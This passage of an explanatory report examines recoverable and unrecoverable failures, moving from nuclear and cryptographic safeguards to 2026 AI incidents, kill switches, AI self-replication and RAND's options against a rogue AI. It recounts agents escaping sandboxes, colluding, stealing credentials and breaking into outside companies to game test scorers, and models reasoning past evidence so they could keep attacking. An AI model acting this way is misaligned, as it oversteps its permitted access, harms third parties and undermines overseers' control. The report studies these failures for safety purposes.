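The preparation also depended on harmless failures. NIST published the candidate methods and invited researchers to break them. In July 2022 it kept one called SIKE for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, showed that an ordinary computer could break a version of it in about an hour. NIST could drop SIKE because it was only a candidate. If governments had been using it to protect their secrets, the damage would have been permanent.

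### Safeguards on nuclear weapons

Nobody can undo a nuclear explosion in a city, so designers of nuclear weapons cannot wait for one and then correct the fault. The United States instead limits the risk in advance. Since 1968, its standard for new weapons has allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of an unintended nuclear explosion in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, and at most a one-in-a-billion chance over a weapon's life in normal conditions.

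Several safeguards work together to meet these limits. Coded locks stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon, and at least two authorised people must be present when anyone handles one. Designers arrange the conventional explosive that sets off the nuclear reaction so that an accidental detonation at a single point should not start that reaction. Newer weapons also contain parts that are meant to fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can damage the switches that keep it from arming.

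The early safeguards were much less reliable. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

Nuclear weapon designers learned a good deal from failures they could survive. In the 1950s they set off the conventional explosive in test devices at one point, and some devices produced an unwanted nuclear yield, which showed that the designs needed to change. When U.S. bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, conventional explosives in their hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. After the second crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. Engineers who build space probes also rely on testing beforehand, because nobody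 can reach the probes for repairs.

The US military has acknowledged 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. That record is encouraging, but 32 accidents are too few to confirm that the chance of an explosion in each was below one in a million. By the rule of three, they rule out only a chance above about 9%. Confidence in the one-in-a-million limit therefore has to come from the weapons' design and from tests of their parts.

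These safeguards also don't stop a government from deliberately starting a war. No nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb. The same rule would put the yearly chance below about 4%, but a chance near that limit would still be very dangerous, and the selection effect makes the limit itself less reliable. The history of nuclear weapons is therefore good evidence that people can guard against permanent harm in advance, but weak evidence that they have made the risk acceptably small.

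### Why insecure systems "basically work fine"

*What can we learn from insecure domains?*, a 2024 post on the internet forum LessWrong, asked why cryptocurrency, ordinary computers and nuclear weapons have not ended in disaster. It described all three as badly secured and prone to error, yet said they "basically work fine". It said there must be a general law behind this and asked how far that law extended.

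One commenter replied that there was no such law and that each domain had its own reasons. Owners of cryptocurrency can keep it offline. Banks detect fraudulent card payments and reverse them. Countries monitor one another's nuclear weapons and try to stop other countries from building any. The author called these explanations "just so" stories, meaning that they were easy to invent afterwards. The commenter answered that they were the real explanations, and that anyone looking for general rules should collect and compare more of them.

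The commenter's approach is more convincing, because the limits on damage in the four large cyber incidents also differed from case to case. Still, in the examples, the safeguards against irreversible harm work in advance. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer or a nuclear strike, and the safeguards there are offline storage and arms control. Banks can reverse a card payment, so they let customers type their card numbers into unfamiliar websites.

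Another commenter thought that computers were more secure than people believed, and that people can usually correct their errors, so a first mistake isn't fatal. The author objected that some mistakes allow no second try, since cryptocurrency sent to the wrong address is gone. This objection confuses losing the money with losing the ability to learn. Someone who sends $50 to the wrong address cannot get it back, but can check the address next time and warn others. This is why careful users send a small amount first.

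Nuclear war is a stronger example for the author, because a first mistake could kill many of the people who would have learned from it. But a further reply questioned whether nuclear weapons belong on a list of things that work fine, given the close calls. It added that fraudsters had stolen roughly $100 billion in pandemic relief, so even ordinary insecure systems may work less well than the author assumed.

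The post also predicted that within two years millions of people would let AI agents spend money, even though the agents would still be easy to hijack with malicious instructions. By November 2026 consumers were increasingly using AI assistants to buy things and pay bills, according to Birchall. Banks can reverse many payments, but Citigroup, HSBC and several others did not want to rely on that alone and had restricted or blocked the assistants' access to accounts.

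### Which reading survives?

The claim that security is manageable only because its failures have been recoverable is too strong. Binance survived a loss it could not reverse, and governments are replacing their encryption before anyone can break it. But nobody has refuted the version of the claim about society as a whole. That would take a long and well-understood record of managing a risk that could destroy society, and the nuclear record is too short and includes too many close calls.

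The cost reading fits the evidence best. Lampson recommends loose controls where people can undo the damage and strict ones where they cannot, and the work on encryption and nuclear weapons follows the same pattern. Cryptocurrency comes closest to a counterexample, because the industry tolerates frequent, irreversible thefts. But Binance could reimburse its customers only because it had enough money in reserve, so they still depended on a form of recovery.

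The view that security depends on recoverable failures is still partly right, because the people preparing for permanent failures also learned from smaller ones that did no lasting harm or that they could survive. Researchers broke SIKE before anyone depended on it, and bomb designers found faults at test sites. They needed failures similar enough to the disaster to learn from, though they did not need to experience the disaster itself.

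This means that AI alignment would not be hopeless even if a failure could be unrecoverable, but developers would have to do the work beforehand instead of repairing the damage afterward.

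## How have AI failures ended so far?

Every AI failure so far has been survivable, and people have largely recovered from the best-documented ones. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users. In 2026 models from four companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The developers stopped the tests they knew about and repaired what they could, but some break-ins went unnoticed for months. The harm stayed small largely because the models were only trying to pass a test.

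### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. It praised almost any idea a user suggested, and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company had returned to an earlier version.

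OpenAI later explained that its tests had "generally looked good" and that the few users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap, since none of them covered the one field that mattered. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good postmortem of a computer outage.

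The repair was much easier than CrowdStrike's. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could replace the model there and users had nothing to fix. OpenAI could also restore the old model by reloading its file, because a trained model is a large file of numbers that ordinary use does not change.

Reloading the file doesn't undo the effects of past conversations. Suppose a user stopped taking a medicine on Saturday because the chatbot praised the decision. A rollback on Tuesday improves the chatbot's next answer, but the user has missed three days of doses and may still think the decision was right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated chatbot endorsing harmful statements. Any resulting harm is hard to count because it is scattered across private conversations.

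A rollback also does not correct the training that caused the problem. OpenAI would probably have produced another sycophantic model if it had used the same user feedback in the same way, so it began to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and added tests for sycophancy. The earlier version may have had a milder form of the fault, since OpenAI described it only as "more balanced".

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

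The failures of 2026 involved agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer).

The agents got around these controls, exchanged messages through a shared internal system and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training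 for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also entered four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two main reasons for this behaviour. The first is that the agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

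The second is that they were trying to satisfy the test's scoring program. Most had already found the right answer by cheating. But some had read the public version of the test, which also checks whether an agent found the answer in the intended way, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

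OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by the agents crashes the shared system |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the system, and agents regain internet access the same day |
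| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

As with the Morris worm, an overload exposed the activity. But the people leading the response did not know about the messages between agents, so they repaired the system and restarted the tests. The agents then returned, much as the Morris worm had to Purdue's patched machines. The alert came 11 days after internet access resumed and almost eight weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw warning signs.

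OpenAI then isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, cancelled the stolen credentials and delayed its largest training runs. CrowdStrike and other outside companies checked OpenAI's findings. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or services. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but nobody can undo the copying of its private code.

The agents could have done much more damage than they did. They had credentials that let them change material on Hugging Face, where many people download models and software. An attacker with the same access might have planted a backdoor in those files, as the SolarWinds intruders did in Orion. The agents had no use for a backdoor because they were looking for test answers.

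OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fitted if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. He did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals.

### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

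In each test, Anthropic asked a Claude model to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access. But a mistake in the setup, which an outside company had built, left the models connected to the internet.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
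- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.
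- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no one at Anthropic interrupted the attacks. The Mythos 5 run ended because its session timed out. PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware, which helped limit the harm.

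Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident and about three to discover the earliest of the others. The first two victims it contacted had not noticed anything. Random checks would probably not have helped, because the first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic used AI to search the records, and later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious.

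Anthropic told the affected organisations, worked on repairs with those it had reached, and set stricter security requirements for outside testers. The company can recover deleted records only if it has a backup. The copied data is probably less dangerous than the email stolen through SolarWinds, because Anthropic itself reported the theft and can delete its copy.

### Mistaken or misaligned?

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that its models had attacked real companies because they had reason to think everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned.

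One experiment helps to explain why. During the incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning treated 72% of what the model found as part of the simulation and mostly did not address whether the rest was real. Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, but the original's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on.

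In another experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the incident and added a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Telling it plainly that one website was real stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

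The internal research model seems to have behaved best, since it stopped on its own. But when Anthropic replayed that run from earlier points, the model usually continued its attack. It therefore stopped partly by luck, just as Maersk was lucky that a power cut saved its directory.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued goals beyond their tasks. When it checked its newer safeguards against this kind of behaviour, the new live monitors reliably blocked it. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

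In a simulated version of the test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the test was simulated.

### Meta, Google and a British test

Meta confirmed a similar break-in, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case involving Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately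 given the model internet access, and the model took actions it was not permitted to take.

These failures happened during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both removed some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but developers need to test their most capable models before they know how dangerous those models are, and a weak sandbox matters most during those tests.

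### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident when another of its agents reached the internet on 20 September. The agent was learning to search a stored copy of the web, but it got past the network restrictions and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

In its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools, until it had fixed the gap and looked for others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. A kill switch had also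 failed during the incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing another set of incidents. Over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that agents found keys to a Department of Education data service but collected only public information. In another case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again.

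OpenAI's response was close to how people manage security. It found a wrong assumption through an incident that did little harm, stopped work for 11 days and changed its controls. But its repairs after July had not prevented the escape in September. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI acknowledged that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It now also monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

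### Why nobody can recall released weights

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o and isolate the model behind the Hugging Face break-in because it controlled the computers that ran them. A developer loses that control if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download them and run the model on their own machines. After the GPT-4o episode, a commentator named Roetzer told Marketing AI Institute that "you can't roll these things back" if the model is open.

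After publishing an AI model, the developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Deleting its own copy has no effect on copies that other people hold. Theft has the same result as publication once the thief has made a copy.

The redundancy that protects backups makes a recall almost hopeless:

chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − dⁿ

Here n is the number of copies and d is the chance that each owner deletes their copy, independently of the others. Anyone who keeps a copy can make more. If 1,000 people have a copy and each is 99% likely to delete it, the chance that at least one copy survives is more than 99.99%. If each is 99.9% likely to delete it, the chance is still about 63%.

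How much this matters depends on the model. A published version of the flattering GPT-4o would have kept flattering people, but each user could have switched to something else. A model that can break into companies is more dangerous because it harms people who did not choose to run it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

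Open weights can also help with repairs. Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own computers to respond to the intrusion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A company with its own copy of a model's weights can keep using the model even if the developer withdraws it or goes offline.

Developers consider irreversibility when they assess risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separately considers reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of models. It argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably mitigate both.

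### Low risk, but mainly because of limited abilities

The same report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for Anthropic's models as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

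They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked it or removed parts, but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions after Anthropic saw the draft. Better access might not have resolved the question. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

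The Morris worm was survivable for a similar reason. The defences against it were poor, but it contained no destructive code. If METR is right, the low risk from Anthropic's July models is also little evidence of how well the defences would work against something more dangerous.

The worm could have done more harm than it did, whereas METR was judging what the models were able to do. The Hugging Face incident is more like the worm, because the agents had enough access to do far more damage than they did.

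A limit on an AI system's abilities is more dependable than a harmless aim, because it holds even if the system's aims change. But the limit is temporary, because AI companies spend billions of dollars making their models more capable. The Morris worm, by contrast, would have stayed harmless to files unless someone rewrote it.

The limit may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR had extensive access to private data this time, and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI speeds up its own development, developers will have less time to improve their safeguards before they need to rely on them.

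## Could an AI that had spread across many networks be shut down?

Once someone notices a problem, a developer can quickly stop a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. If copies were running on thousands of machines that nobody had listed, no known method would reliably stop them all. But the most capable models need expensive hardware, which limits where copies could run and how fast they could spread.

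### A model on its developer's own computers

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for halting its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks these jobs and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job must repeatedly request output from the software that runs the model, and that software refuses the job's next request once staff or a monitoring program marks it as stopped. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

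If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is adding other research. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services run on a separate system with its own shutdown procedures.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. When an agent reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The failed kill switch may explain part of the delay. If staff spent most of the time deciding what to do, a faster halt would have helped very little.

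OpenAI has tried to speed up the decision to pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts: staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system now also stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but restarting a job is easier than undoing a break-in.

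A halt system can't help with an attack that nobody notices. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten tests and missed 20 of them in all ten, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

Control Room also works only while a model depends on OpenAI's computers. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets employees use it outside the isolated research environment, which gives the model access to the internet and the company's source code. If a model copied its weights to an outside machine, the copy could run without OpenAI's permission.

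### Why an AI could be harder to remove than a worm

Every copy of the Morris worm followed the same instructions. Once people had worked out those instructions, they could keep every copy out of a computer by creating a folder with the right name. Administrators stopped Slammer's traffic by blocking one network port. Some later malware rewrites parts of its own code to avoid detection, but only in ways its author planned.

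An AI agent can respond to defences its developer never considered. If people block one route, it can look for another, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. It could also read the advice security companies publish on removing it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calls firewalls and malware detection "essential" but possibly "insufficient".

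Clean-up is a race between copying and removal:

copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 + b) × (1 − r)

Here b is the number of new copies that each copy makes in a day, and r is the share of all copies that people then remove. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and each makes one more every day. If people remove 60% a day, the total falls by a fifth each day and the last copy is gone after about six weeks. If the copies get better at hiding and people remove only 40% a day, the total grows by a fifth each day.

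The removal rate, r, usually rises during a worm outbreak as people learn how the worm works and share the fix, but an AI could adapt to each new defence and bring r back down. People would also have to find every copy, because a single remaining one could start spreading again.

### The hardware a copy would need

Slammer was 376 bytes long, and any computer with the vulnerable software could run it. A large AI model is far bigger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about 1.8 billion times the size of Slammer.

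To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the memory of the chips it runs on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so DeepSeek-R1 needs nine of them just to hold its parameters. DeepSeek-R1 would fill the memory of 42 laptops with 16 gigabytes each, and would run very slowly if the laptops had to pass data to each other over the internet. Developers can compress a model, but heavy compression makes it less capable.

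Large models also take longer to copy. Sending 671 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about an hour and a half. If every copy immediately found another suitable server, the number of copies would double every hour and a half and reach 1,000 after about 15 hours. That is slower than the Morris worm, which took about 11 hours to infect 1,000 machines. With a connection ten times as fast, which many data centres have, reaching 1,000 copies would take about an hour and a half.

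Hardware costs money too. If a suitable server rents for $20 an hour, running 1,000 copies would cost $480,000 a day. An AI system would have to earn or steal that money, or take over servers whose owners might notice that their most expensive machines were busy. A theft as large as the one from Binance would cover the rent for about 36 years, so cost would do little to limit a system that is good at stealing, although a rental company could still cut it off.

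These limits slow copying, which makes clean-up easier. If each of the 10,000 copies could make only one new copy every five days, removing 40% of all copies a day would get rid of them in about four weeks.

The limits don't apply equally to every kind of AI. Small models run on ordinary computers, and many people already have copies of published ones. An agent can also be a short program that sends requests to a model on a company's servers. Such a program could spread as easily as a worm, but the company could disable every copy by refusing their requests, much as Control Room does.

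In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of the separate skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Those results are now old, and the break-ins of 2026 show that models have since become much better at getting into other people's computers. In those break-ins the models stayed on their developers' machines, so the attacks ended when the runs did.

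The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need a valid licence to run, so that the authorities could disable chips an AI had taken over. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to require it, and chips already in use would not have it.

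### RAND's three last resorts

Suppose ordinary clean-up has failed and an AI that has spread around the world is about to cause a catastrophe. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three things the United States might then do alone and at short notice: set off an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the internet, or send other AI programs against the rogue system.

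Vermeer left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because they would not have worldwide reach. Vermeer's pessimism therefore applies only to the three last resorts.

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and electronics. The aim would be to destroy the computers the AI runs on or their power supply. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to ruin many small components.

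But a building with metal walls and no windows reduces the pulse to about a tenth, and data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can know how much equipment a pulse would disable without setting off a real one. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

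The pulse could also destroy the electricity and communications that people would need to continue the fight. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, it might recover before people did. To other nuclear powers, the pulse would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might retaliate. If the authorities knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power there instead, with far less damage. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option.

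**A global internet shutdown.** This would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and for its copies to work together. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of them are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
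- **Names.** The internet's directory turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would fail about a day after those servers stopped, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables link the world's networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and companies' private cables would carry some of the rest.

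Shutting down the internet would also interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and parts of the power and water supply. The internet has so many alternative routes that Vermeer thinks it is impossible to physically disconnect all of it quickly enough to be useful.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine, and coordinate that work without the internet. If there were 10,000 copies that could make no new ones, and people kept removing 40% of the remaining copies each day, they would finish in less than three weeks. If the loss of communications cut that rate to 10%, they would need almost three months. The same problem arose in 1988, when sites that disconnected to escape the Morris worm also cut themselves off from the fixes.

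Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could be sent against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown, and Vermeer considers them more likely to work, though neither exists yet.

A hunter/killer AI might have an important advantage over the rogue AI, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to gather computing power from scattered machines it had broken into. But the hunter/killer might need as much freedom to act as the rogue AI to win, which would make it hard to control. A built-in kill switch would help people stop it afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

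A simpler version of this idea has already gone wrong. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

### An exercise with officials and analysts

RAND also asked people to play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security and respond to an AI that had spread. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of this two-hour exercise, which began in spring 2025. Of the fifty participants, seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

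In the exercise's opening scenario, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread around the world and were taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

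In the first half, the players struggled mainly because the right response depended on who the attacker was. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and they could hardly do both. In the real Hugging Face incident, five days passed between the company announcing the intrusion and OpenAI saying that its models were responsible. OpenAI could work this out from its own records, but an AI running on stolen computers might leave no such records with any company.

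Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of essential services, isolate data centres that might be compromised and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, and they thought the government could do little to shut down particular ones. Foreign companies had made many of the machines, and an ordinary off switch might not work on one the AI controlled. Some players therefore wanted switches physically built into the equipment.

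By the second half of the exercise, many players thought an effective response might be "nearly impossible." The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread worldwide, so this doesn't show that a real AI would be unstoppable. The exercise is better evidence of how prepared the government was, since experienced officials could see that they lacked a plan and the means to carry one out.

Cooperation with China may have a better starting point than the players feared. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. But domestic plans alone would not make either government trust the other's account of an attack.

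### Preparing before an AI spreads

Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have worked extensively on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do after it happens. Somani and colleagues found that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, officials might still be debating whether to act while the AI spreads.

Their main recommendations cover three stages:

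- **Detection.** Governments and developers should agree on what counts as loss of control and how to recognise it. They should improve their tests, share information and keep track of computing resources.
- **Escalation.** Developers should decide in advance who must act on a warning, and practise doing so. Governments should consider making developers report serious incidents, and should protect employees who raise concerns.
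- **Containment.** Developers should prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible, and support research into better ones. Governments should help protect model weights from theft.

Keeping track of computing resources would be especially useful against copies on unlisted machines. If the authorities already knew where most of the powerful AI chips were, they could start with the data centres that house them instead of searching every computer, and they could also cut the power to a few buildings.

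Some incidents will happen despite these preparations. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to correct mistakes. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems faster and more complicated, so countries should prepare to withstand accidents as well as try to prevent them.

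Jackson argues that this would also help a country compete. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI now, gains $100 billion a year from it and loses $60 billion a year to accidents. A second country starts three years later with the same gains, but loses only $20 billion a year because it has prepared well. The second country catches up six years after the first one started, and then stays ahead. The comparison works only if the accidents are survivable, because a country cannot make up later for a failure that destroys it.

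The players in RAND's exercise wanted similar preparations, especially secure communications and backup systems for essential services. Officials could use these before they knew who was behind an attack, and would need them if they had to shut down the internet themselves. Backup systems would let people keep water and power running while they removed the AI, which might take weeks or months.

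## Could people still correct a failure of far more capable AI?

If AI systems disempowered humanity, people would no longer have the power to correct the failure. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will ever be capable of this, and about how much people can learn beforehand from weaker systems.

### Why safe tests may not be enough

Engineers usually find out what works by watching things fail. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that they cannot do this with an AI able to kill everyone. People can safely experiment only on systems that lack that ability, so the first system that has it will have an opportunity that no tested system had. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, a test that a patient thief would pass by repaying the loan.

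Yudkowsky uses three historical failures to argue that good engineering makes this kind of problem easier but doesn't remove it. The first is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA lost after six years on Mars when a software update left it unable to receive further updates. NASA could fix many faults by sending an update, but not a fault in the system that received updates. Similarly, AI developers can retrain or shut down a faulty model unless the fault causes the model to stop them.

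NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars in 1993. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months without gravity.

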